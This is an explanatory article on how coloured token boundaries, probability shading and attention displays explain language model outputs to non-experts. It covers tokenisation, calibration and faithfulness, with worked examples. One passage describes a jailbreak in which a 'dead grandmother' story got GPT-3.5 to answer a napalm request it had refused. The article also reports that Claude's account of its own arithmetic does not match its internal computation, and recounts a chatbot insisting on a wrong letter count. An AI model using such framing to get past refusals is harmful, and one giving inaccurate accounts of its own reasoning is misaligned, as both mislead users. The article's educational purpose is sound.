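# Token colouring and attention displays as explanations of language model outputs for non-experts

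## What are tokens, probabilities and attention?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people who use one, in a chatbot or a writing tool, see only the finished text. Some interfaces colour that text to explain it. They may tint the fragments the model works in, shade each word by the probability the model assigned it, or let the reader select a word and see which earlier words the model drew on. Researchers and developers built most tools of this last kind, called attention displays, largely to study and repair models. Whether colour displays also help lay readers, who use language models without training in how they work, depends first on what the colours represent.

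If a language model continues the prompt "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the result is false, because the capital is Canberra. A current model would be unlikely to make this mistake. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny model by today's standards, gets the capital right in a sample answer from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026). But a similar error appears in a transcript from *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), where a small reasoning model working on where the Sydney Opera House stands wrote "Then there's Sydney, which is the capital" and ended up placing the building in Petersham.

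### From text to the next word

Before the model can process the prompt, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. A token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because the last word splits into "em" and "powers". The tokeniser makes its cuts based on patterns in the text developers used to build it, and common words usually stay whole. The example prompt can therefore be five tokens: "The", "capital", "of", "Australia", "is".

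The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through its layers, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed set of tens of thousands of tokens or more. In a made-up example, "Canberra" might get 0.55, "Sydney" 0.30 and "not" 0.02, with the remaining 0.13 spread over all the other tokens. These are generation probabilities, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to tokens based on all the text before them.

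Software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A setting called temperature concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens or spreads it more evenly, and other settings limit the draw to the most probable tokens. In a random draw without these adjustments, "Sydney" would come up about three times in ten, even though the model gave the right answer the highest probability. A false word can therefore be either the model's most probable token or an unlucky draw, and someone reading the finished sentence cannot tell which.

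The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, now with six tokens instead of five. The next set of probabilities depends on text that includes "Sydney", so each word of a continuation such as "which is also the country's largest city" may be highly probable, even though "Sydney" was a mistake. No step in this process checks whether the sentence is true. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that basic training always requires a guess at the next word, so developers need further training to make a model decline when it lacks the answer.

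### Inside the layers

A language model turns tokens into probabilities by passing them through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyse, has 12 layers. Each contains 12 parallel attention heads, followed by a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP). *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the usual outline, in which attention heads move information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers transform the information at each position separately.

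The model computes the next-token probabilities from the list of numbers at the last position, which in the example belongs to "is". The word "is" does not favour one country over another, so the model has to move information about Australia to that position. For each token it processes, a head gives that token and every earlier one an attention weight, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the head draws on it. The weights add up to 1, so a head that draws heavily on "Australia" can draw only a little on "The".

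Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 small, using 15 countries and 15 phrasings of the capital question. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over all the prompts, which obscures the country's identity, and measured how far the score of the right capital fell. The fall was largest for two of the 144 heads, both of which put most of their attention weight on the country's name and carried information about the country to the last position. A feed-forward layer near the top of the stack then shifted the numbers at that position from pointing more towards the country to pointing more towards the capital.

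Even there, the roles of attention and feed-forward layers overlap, since one of the two heads could turn some countries into capitals by itself. The roles also vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking the early feed-forward layers hurt factual recall in most GPT-family models, but in most Qwen models the early attention layers were central. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a standard account in which attention passes information along and feed-forward layers supply the facts, but adds that several mechanisms contribute to the answer at once.

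There is stronger evidence that information moves from one position to another. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the internal numbers from one prompt into another in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were fill-in-the-blank items on topics such as capitals, plurals and verb tenses. For example, replacing the numbers for "France" with those for "Japan" should change the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo" if those numbers control the answer. In the early and middle layers, swaps succeeded 90 to 100% of the time at the position of the country (or verb, or noun), but only about 2.4% of the time at the last position. In the late layers the pattern reversed, with 88 to 97% success at the last position and 2 to 4% at the original one. A display of one head in one layer shows only one step of this process, so a reader who opens the wrong layer may miss the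 transfer.

### Four things a colour can stand for

Colours on a sentence such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can show several different things, and *Find By Idea* (Martens, 2025), a master's thesis on explaining language models to ordinary users, covers the main ones. Boundary colouring gives adjacent tokens different colours only to show where each begins and ends. Probability colouring shades each output token or word by its generation probability. An attention display shades or links tokens by attention weight, usually for one token the reader selects. Colours can also show influence scores (also called attribution or saliency), which estimate how much a piece of input changed the output. Researchers obtain these scores by removing or altering the input, or by using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

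Now imagine the sentence with "Australia" in dark blue and every other word pale.

| The colour stands for | Question it answers | What the dark "Australia" means |
|---|---|---|
| Token boundaries | How does the tokeniser divide the text? | A token begins and ends here; the darkness itself means nothing |
| Generation probability | How expected was this word? | The model gave "Australia" a high probability after "The capital of", or a low one if the designer reversed the scale |
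| Attention weight | Where did a head draw information from? | One head in one layer drew mainly on "Australia" for the selected token |
| Influence score | What changed the output? | Without "Australia", the probability of "Sydney" would be very different |

Only the last row supports the interpretation that "Australia" mattered most to the answer, but someone who sees the shaded sentence without a legend will probably interpret it that way.

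The token boundaries, probabilities and attention weights all come from one ordinary run of the model. An influence score instead measures the effect of a change to the input, which somebody has to choose and the tool often has to test in a further run. Deleting "Australia" leaves the broken prompt "The capital of is", while replacing it with "France" leaves a good prompt with a different right answer, so the two changes may give different scores. Martens also notes that random draws can produce different outputs from identical prompts, so a changed answer need not be due to the changed input. Comparing the probabilities of "Sydney" instead of the words drawn avoids this problem, provided the interface has access to those probabilities.

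None of the four quantities measures truth. Probability comes closest, but only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Lv and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gave "Paris" a probability of just 5.53% after "The capital of France is", partly because "safe" continuations such as "not" can also follow. A display that marked improbable words as suspect would therefore have flagged the correct answer. They raised the probability to 25.93% by suppressing the final layer's tendency to favour frequent words.

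### Learning, understanding, trusting

People want different things from an explanation, and experiments measure them differently. A student may want to learn how language models work in general. A puzzled user may want to know why the model produced one particular output, such as "Sydney". Someone about to copy the answer into a school essay needs to decide whether to trust it. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between studying a model's inner workings, explaining a particular prediction, and trust, which it defines as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. On trust, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats calibration as fundamental for end users, who need to know when they can rely on a model.

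A quiz can test general learning. Cho and colleagues compared how well an interactive picture of GPT-2, a blog post and a video helped 90 non-experts understand the concepts. For a single output, researchers may ask people whether they feel they understand it, or test whether they can predict what the model would do with a different input. These two measures can disagree. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, warns that people sometimes think they understand a model better than they do. Testing trust requires a separate task that mixes right and wrong answers. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists the usual measures, including overreliance (accepting a model's output when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

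Success on one measure is weak evidence for success on another. In *Why not both?* (2023), explanations improved people's scores on nine multiple-choice questions about how a model behaved, but information about the model's uncertainty did not. This result doesn't count against uncertainty information, which is more obviously useful for deciding when to doubt an answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested written explanations instead of colours and found a sharper split between feeling that one understands an AI's answer and noticing that it is wrong. The study recruited high-school graduates online, 25 for each of five conditions, and showed them AI answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who read a one-sided argument for the answer rated it helpful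 for understanding how the AI got there in 83% of responses, and they accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Both figures were the highest of any condition. People who saw no explanation accepted 54% of the wrong answers. With about a hundred wrong answers per condition, that difference is roughly four judgments, too few to establish that the arguments did harm. But feeling that they understood did little to stop participants from accepting wrong answers. The feeling was also misplaced, because a different model had written the arguments after the answers were produced.

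### Plausible and faithful

An explanation of that kind is plausible without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. For example, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one computing a rough total and another working out the last digit. Yet when a user asks how it reached 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers' tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so Claude may also use other paths, but the schoolbook account does not match what they found.

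An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a model for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the model had memorised 120, the faithful explanation would be that it had done so, which would teach the student nothing about factorials. Writing out the multiplication would help the student more, however the model had reached its answer.

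Highlighted words raise the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues also describe GPT-3.5 refusing a request for instructions to produce napalm, with an explanation that listed "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. A longer prompt containing both words, which set the request in a story about a dead grandmother, got an answer. They conclude that the refusal did not really rest on the word "napalm". The evidence is too thin to show this, since the word may have counted against the request both times and the story may have outweighed it. Still, the user could not tell from the highlights that changing the framing would be enough to get an answer.

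In the Australian example, a display that darkened "capital" and "Australia" would satisfy nearly everyone, because those are the words a person would pick. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with people's. This agreement cannot establish that the two words produced "Sydney". Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself, such as erasing the supposedly important words to see whether the output changes, and even these are indirect. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

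A heat map's usefulness also doesn't show that it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical heat map that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the coloured content words more convincing, accept those answers more often, and so make better decisions, even though every map would misinform them about which words the model had used.

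## What does colouring token boundaries explain?

Boundary colouring is the simplest of the four displays, and it can be exactly right. The software consultancy Scott Logic describes a boundary-colouring tool built by one of its developers. The program loads a particular model's tokeniser, converts the text into tokens, turns each token back into readable characters and colours the tokens in a repeating cycle, so a token may be blue only because the previous one was green.

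### How a tokeniser decides where to cut

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, an old data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to splitting words. The technique starts from single letters, repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and stops after a chosen number of merges.

Suppose the text used to build the tokeniser contains only "rain" five times, "train" four times, "pain" three times and "trail" twice. The letter pair "ai" appears in all 14 words, more often than any other pair, so it becomes the first new token.

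| Merge | Most frequent pair | Times it occurs | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + i | 14 | r·ai·n, t·r·ai·n, p·ai·n, t·r·ai·l |
| 2 | ai + n | 12 | r·ain, t·r·ain, p·ain, t·r·ai·l |
| 3 | r + ain | 9 | rain, t·rain, p·ain, t·r·ai·l |
| 4 | t + rain | 4 | rain, train, p·ain, t·r·ai·l |

The vocabulary now has 11 tokens, made up of the seven original letters and four merged pieces. To split a new word, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order. "Plain" starts as five letters. The first merge joins "a" and "i", the second adds "n", and the other two don't apply, which leaves "p", "l" and "ain".

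This procedure does not depend on meaning. "Rain" became a building block of "train" although the words are unrelated, and "trail" stayed in four pieces because it appeared only twice. Real tokenisers work the same way on a much larger scale. Meta's Llama 3.2 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Scott Logic. After splitting a text, the tokeniser replaces each token with an identification number, and the model receives only these numbers.

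### What the colours show

A lay reader who pastes a paragraph into a token-colouring tool can see that the model works with tokens rather than letters or dictionary words. Rare words, names and typing errors are split into several colours. Many tokenisers include the space before a word in its first token, so the coloured block starts slightly to the left of the word.

Small changes in spelling or punctuation can move token boundaries. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry", with and without a capital, a space or a bracket in front, and GPT-4's tokeniser needs 22 different tokens to cover them. GPT-4's tokeniser splits the plain word into "str", "aw" and "berry", while the tokeniser of GPT-4o, a later model, splits it into "st", "raw" and "berry". A display is therefore correct only for the model whose tokeniser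 it uses, and some companies keep their tokenisers private. For recent Claude models, outsiders can get a text's token count from Anthropic's servers, but they cannot look up the boundaries.

The colours can also show that a tokeniser treats languages unequally. A sentence and its translation often break into very different numbers of blocks. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured this on 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. The table gives each language's tokenisation premium, which is the number of tokens in the translation for every token in the English original.

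| Language | OpenAI (o200k) | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Google (Gemma 3) | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Companies usually charge for model access by the token, so these ratios affect what people pay. At the same price per token, input that costs $1.00 in English costs $1.31 to $1.58 in French on the seven tokenisers Serval compared. A model can also take in less French than English at once. A limit of 128,000 tokens holds an amount of French text that would take only 81,000 to 98,000 tokens in English.

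The differences come mainly from the text each tokeniser was trained on and how it was designed, as the Hindi row suggests. Unfamiliar alphabets do not fully explain them. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, had the highest ratio of the languages tested on GPT-4o's tokeniser, above Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Arabic.

But counting coloured blocks can mislead. The Claude tokeniser Serval measured uses about 84,000 tokens for the English sentences, while the others use 52,000 to 54,000, so different companies' prices per token aren't directly comparable. A low count can also mean that text was lost. *Inherited Weights* (2026) describes tokenisers that replace long stretches of an unsupported script with a single "unknown" token. A boundary display would show each stretch as one block, although the model had received none of the text inside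 it.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Explanations of tokens often use the example of "strawberry", which leading language models long said contained two r's instead of three. Scott Logic attributes "almost all" such errors to tokenisation, because a model that receives "str", "aw" and "berry" has no access to the individual letters. Coloured boundaries make this explanation easy to grasp, and it is partly right. The identification number for "berry" does not show how the token is spelled, so a model has to learn from its training text that it contains two r's.

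Rabe and colleagues tested how much hiding a token's spelling from a model affects letter counting. They trained two small models on the same data with the same tokeniser, but in one they added each token's spelling to the numbers that represent it. That model counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other, so hidden spelling causes some of the errors. But the better model still got almost three-quarters of the answers wrong, and a display of token boundaries would look identical for both models.

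The position of token boundaries seems to matter less. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, had eight models count every letter in 10,000 words. When a letter occurred twice, the models made about as many errors whether the two copies were in the same token or in different ones. The letters are hidden from the model either way, so this doesn't show that hidden spelling is harmless. Most models rarely reported letters that were absent from a word, and made most of their mistakes on letters that appeared more than once. They seem to have identified roughly which letters were there but failed to add them up.

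Uzan and Pinter (2025) found a similar result with seven models in *CharBench*. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether a model counted a letter correctly (−0.05 on average, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) correlated more strongly. Tokens mattered more when models had to say where in a word a letter first appears, and models made more errors on this task if the letter was inside a long token.

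The best evidence that tokenisation causes errors comes from a slightly different task, stating how many letters a word has. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on this task. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so tokenisation cannot explain all of this fall. A fairer comparison is between English words and random strings of the same lengths, because tokenisers split the random strings into shorter pieces (1.9 letters per token, against 3.2 for English). Across all the tasks, 25 of 197 such comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. Packing many letters into one token does seem to reduce accuracy, but usually not enough to produce a clear difference.

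Some errors arise well after tokenisation. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When asked for a count whose correct answer was one, two or three, most did little better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers could recover the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. The last layers then moved probability away from the right answer, in one Qwen model mostly towards "1". The classifier's accuracy shows that the information was available despite the token boundaries, but not that the models did the count themselves.

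*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral clip from September 2026 in which ChatGPT's voice mode spells out "seventeen" letter by letter and then insists that it contains three e's. The assistant claimed to be running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee said that it was an older model. The clip is only an anecdote, but the model had just listed all four e's, so here too hidden spelling does not fully explain the error.

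The strongest current models rarely make mistakes on tasks of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple mathematical and symbolic tasks, including reversing and editing strings, but gives no separate score for counting letters. A model's score is the chance that it gets all 16 answers right when given four similar prompts four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%, although the researchers had picked tasks that earlier models found difficult. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, scored 46.5%. Gemini 4 Carbon dropped from 97.5% to 55.1% when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned before answering, a change that does not affect how the tokeniser splits the prompt. Rabe and colleagues noted in January 2026 that many models had improved on the original "strawberry" question but that recent ones still made mistakes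 on small variants of it.

Colouring token boundaries can show a reader why a model can't read the letters in a word directly. To explain why one model miscounts letters and another doesn't, the reader would also need to know about the models' training, their reasoning and what happens in their layers.

### What the colours leave out

A boundary display looks much the same whether an answer is true or false. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" are each one token, then "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" have the same pattern of colours. If a tokeniser splits "Canberra", the true answer has more coloured pieces than the false one, but only because the name was less common in the text used to train the tokeniser.

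The colours also cannot show why the model produced a particular word. A tokeniser can split text without running the language model, so the display would colour a page of Dickens in the same way as a chatbot's reply. It contains no information about the model's alternatives, its confidence or its use of the prompt.

This makes it hard to accept all of Martens's claims for token colouring. In his thesis, he suggests that it "can help uncover biases or unexpected behaviours in model outputs". He argues that if a model produces an unusual word, tracing the coloured tokens can help to show whether a rare token, an ambiguous prefix or a bad split caused it. The colours do show that an odd word consists of several pieces, which is a reasonable place to start looking. But ordinary words are also split into pieces, so the split alone doesn't show that anything went wrong there. An investigator would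 also want to know how probable each piece was and what else the model might have written, which boundary colours don't show.

A model can sometimes produce the same word from different tokens. With the toy vocabulary above, for example, it could produce "train" as one token or as "t" followed by "rain". A tool that splits the finished text again would show a single token in both cases. The kind of tracing Martens has in mind therefore requires a tool that records the tokens as the model generates them.

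The claim about bias holds only for bias in how a tokeniser splits text. Colours can show that a tokeniser breaks up Khmer far more than English, or some people's names more than others, but they don't reveal prejudice in what a model writes. Martens's own example of gender bias, in which a model links "she" to "nurse" and "he" to "doctor", comes from an attention display. Both pronouns are single tokens in most tokenisers, so boundary colouring would show no difference between them. Martens offers no experiment in support of token colouring, and his user study tested a different tool, which showed people training examples similar to the conversation. It is therefore an open question whether lay readers can use coloured tokens to trace odd words or spot bias. Teaching tools that display tokens have the more modest aim of showing how text enters the model.

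Readers may also see meaning in colours that have none. Someone who has used an attention display could assume that a red token matters more than a yellow one in a token colouring display too. Red and green are especially risky because people associate them with wrong and right. In the Australian example, a cycle of red, yellow, green and blue would make "Australia", the fourth token, blue. Adding a one-token word to the front of the sentence would turn it red, even though the country and the model's answer were the same. A designer can avoid most of this confusion by using two pale neutral shades, or thin lines between the tokens instead of colours, and adding a note that these only mark where tokens begin and end.

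## What does it mean when a word is coloured by its probability?

Probability colouring, unlike boundary colouring, shows how high or low a probability the model gave each word. Willison's *A token-wise likelihood visualizer for GPT-2* describes an early example by Linus Lee, an essay in which the colour of each word shows how "surprising" it was to GPT-2. Schultheis and John's *Llama-Annotate* (2024) presents a tool that also lists the model's other candidate tokens at each position. The shade a reader sees depends on the model's probabilities and on several choices by the designer.

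### From scores to colours

The last step of a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores, which can be any positive or negative numbers, into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

probability of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

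The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between scores. In the made-up example where "Canberra" has a probability of 0.55 and "Sydney" 0.30, the score of "Canberra" is about 0.6 higher, because 0.55 is about 1.8 times 0.30 and exp(0.6) is about 1.8. The temperature setting divides all the scores by the same number before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap doubles to 1.2, and "Canberra" becomes more than three times as probable as "Sydney". A tool can colour words by the probabilities before or after this adjustment, and the shades will differ.

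Software usually provides the logprob, the natural logarithm of the generation probability. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, while 0.95 becomes −0.05, 0.30 becomes −1.20 and 0.01 becomes −4.61. Logprobs are convenient because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, whose product quickly becomes tiny in a long text.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe how they coloured words in a display they built for an experiment on medical questions. They took the logprobs from GPT-4o mini, removed punctuation and formatting symbols, and averaged the logprobs of the pieces that make up each word. They then gave each word an uncertainty score, 1 − exp(average logprob), and shaded its background a darker red the higher the score. Users could point at a word to see its score, or set a threshold so that only words above it kept their colour.

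Averaging is only one way to join the pieces. Suppose that a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8.

| How the display joins the pieces | Calculation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the probabilities | 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8) | 0.64 |
| Uses the least probable piece | 1 − 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Averages the logprobs | 1 − exp((−0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223) ÷ 3) | 0.29 |
| Averages the probabilities | 1 − (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.27 |

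With a threshold of 0.6, only the first display would colour the word. Its product has a clear meaning, the probability that the model writes exactly these three pieces in a row, but words with many pieces tend to come out darker. Averaging removes this effect of length, but it can hide uncertainty about the first piece. Once a model has written the first piece of a name, the remaining pieces are often almost certain. If the pieces of a name have probabilities of 0.30, 0.99 and 0.99, averaging the logprobs gives an uncertainty of 0.34. If the tokeniser had kept the name whole, with a probability of 0.30, the uncertainty would be 0.70. A display that averages can therefore make rare names look more certain than common ones, and it can have the same effect on words in languages that the tokeniser breaks into many pieces.

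The colour scale also affects which differences in probability a reader can see. *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions*, a tutorial for the ELI5 programming library, colours tokens in proportion to their logprobs. On that scale, a token with a probability of 0.0001 is twice as far from certainty as one with a probability of 0.01. On the scale that Villavicencio and colleagues used, the same tokens have uncertainties of 0.9999 and 0.99, so their colours would look identical.

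### Entropy and rank

A display can also colour each position by its entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the possible tokens:

entropy = −sum of (probability × logprob) over all tokens

The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability is spread over more tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that entropy is a property of the position and does not depend on which token the software then picks. Rank is a simpler measure. It is the chosen token's place in a list ordered from most to least probable.

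Three made-up cases show how these quantities differ.

| Case | Options | Token written | Probability | Rank | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | "Canberra" 0.90, "Sydney" 0.10 | "Sydney" | 0.10 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Name for a new variable in a program | Ten names with 0.10 each | Any of the ten | 0.10 | Joint 1 | 2.30 |
| Confident mistake | "Sydney" 0.95, "Canberra" 0.05 | "Sydney" | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 |

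Probability colouring gives the unlucky draw and the variable name the same dark shade, although only the draw produced an error. Entropy colouring makes the variable name the darkest of the three examples. Rank colouring darkens only the unlucky draw. All three methods leave the confident mistake pale.

### Why dark words can be right and pale words wrong

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, separate three kinds of uncertainty that all lower a token's probability. The first is about what to mention, as when the next words of a biography might give either the year a person graduated or the subject they studied. The second is about wording, as when "art" and "painting" would both do. The third is about the fact itself, as when the model divides its probability between "painting", "acting"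 and "sculpture". Only the third is a reason to suspect an error, but a probability display combines all three.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a product description. After "$1,", a model might give high probabilities to both "699" and "499". These prices contradict each other, so at most one can be right. A few words later, the model might divide its probability between "an" and "the", where neither choice would introduce an error. Both places would have the same dark shade.

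ELI5's tutorial gives one example where the display works well and one where it fails. In the first, it asks GPT-4o to list the properties of a table lamp from a description that does not mention the price, and to estimate the price if necessary. The model answers "150.00", and the display correctly shows much lower confidence in this number than in the material, which the description gives as metal. In the second, the tutorial has the model discuss the likely price before filling in the list. The model estimates a range of $150 to $300, picks the midpoint, $225, and repeats it in the list with very high confidence. The price is still a guess, but the model made that guess several sentences earlier and only has to copy the number into the list.

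"Sydney" could reach 0.95 in the same way if an earlier sentence of the answer had already named it as the capital. It could also reach 0.95 if the model had learned the wrong answer. A probability display can't reveal that kind of mistake because it is based only on the model's own probabilities.

The AUC measures how well a score separates false statements from true ones. It is the chance that a random false item gets a higher uncertainty than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores on Llama-3.3-70B. A score based on the probability of the chosen tokens had an AUC of 0.81 for short trivia answers. The AUC fell to 0.71 for names, dates and similar details in long answers, and to 0.64 in long answers to medical questions. Entropy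 did about as well. In a short answer, most of the uncertainty is probably about the fact, while a long answer leaves much more room for different wordings and topics. Probability colours are therefore less reliable in long answers, where a reader would most want help.

A related result comes from masked diffusion language models. Most chatbots write from left to right, but these models start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. They can also blank out a token with low confidence and try again, which only helps if the wrong tokens have low confidence. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this on three such models. They took short, working computer programs, replaced one token in each with another of the same type, such as "==" with "!=", and kept only the programs that then failed their tests. The wrong token had the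 lowest confidence in just 9 to 18% of cases. It was among the five lowest in 51 to 77%, so even a display that coloured five tokens would often miss the error, and at least four of the five would be false alarms.

Dream-7B had the widest average gap in confidence between correct and wrong tokens, but it was also the worst at ranking the wrong token lowest. A display can therefore give wrong tokens a different shade on average and still mark a correct token as the least probable. These percentages don't carry over to ordinary chatbots. The usual training for masked diffusion models scores only their guesses for the blanks, so it doesn't teach them to give a low probability to a wrong token that is already visible. The researchers also planted the errors, whereas a chatbot's display shows probabilities for text the model has just written.

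### Forking tokens in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and some interfaces show it. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, so the model had practically no alternative to them. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672.

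The words with the highest average entropy were often ones that connect or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "suppose" and "because". The tokens with the lowest included word endings and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", because different choices there can lead the reasoning down different paths. To test this, they changed the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, separately for the two groups. Lowering it at the forking tokens reduced the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it worked far better at the forking tokens than at the others, where it could produce nonsense.

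They also found that these tokens matter for training. They trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as it did with all the tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model did better than with all of them, by 11 points on the 2025 competition.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* shows that the high-entropy group as a whole matters, but many tokens in it may not be forks. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the function of tokens to identify those that plan the next stage of a solution. Most of these planning tokens had high entropy, but they made up fewer than 10% of all high-entropy tokens. Many of the rest varied the phrasing or a calculation but not the overall approach.

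If an interface coloured a model's working by entropy, words like "wait" and "suppose" would often be dark. A dark "wait" doesn't mean the model made a mistake, and an arithmetic error could be pale. To find out whether the choice of a dark word affected the rest of the working, someone would have to let the model continue from the alternative words and compare the results.

### How training affects calibration

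If a model is calibrated, answers with a confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.90, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.60, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

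A base model, trained only to predict the next token, tends to be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Training penalises the model by the negative logprob of the token that really came next. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives one a probability of 0.70 when it is right only 60% of the time. The average penalty is 0.696, but it would fall to 0.673 if the model lowered that probability to 0.60. Training reduces the average penalty, so it moves the model's confidence towards its accuracy.

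Later training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often has no such penalty. Developers may reward answers that people prefer or that pass a check, and a right answer gets the same reward whatever probability the model gave it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On those benchmarks, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

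Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect in six models whose base versions are public. They asked multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. The table compares each base model with its assistant version in the usual chat format.

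| Model | Accuracy of base model | Accuracy of assistant | Calibration error of base model | Calibration error of assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
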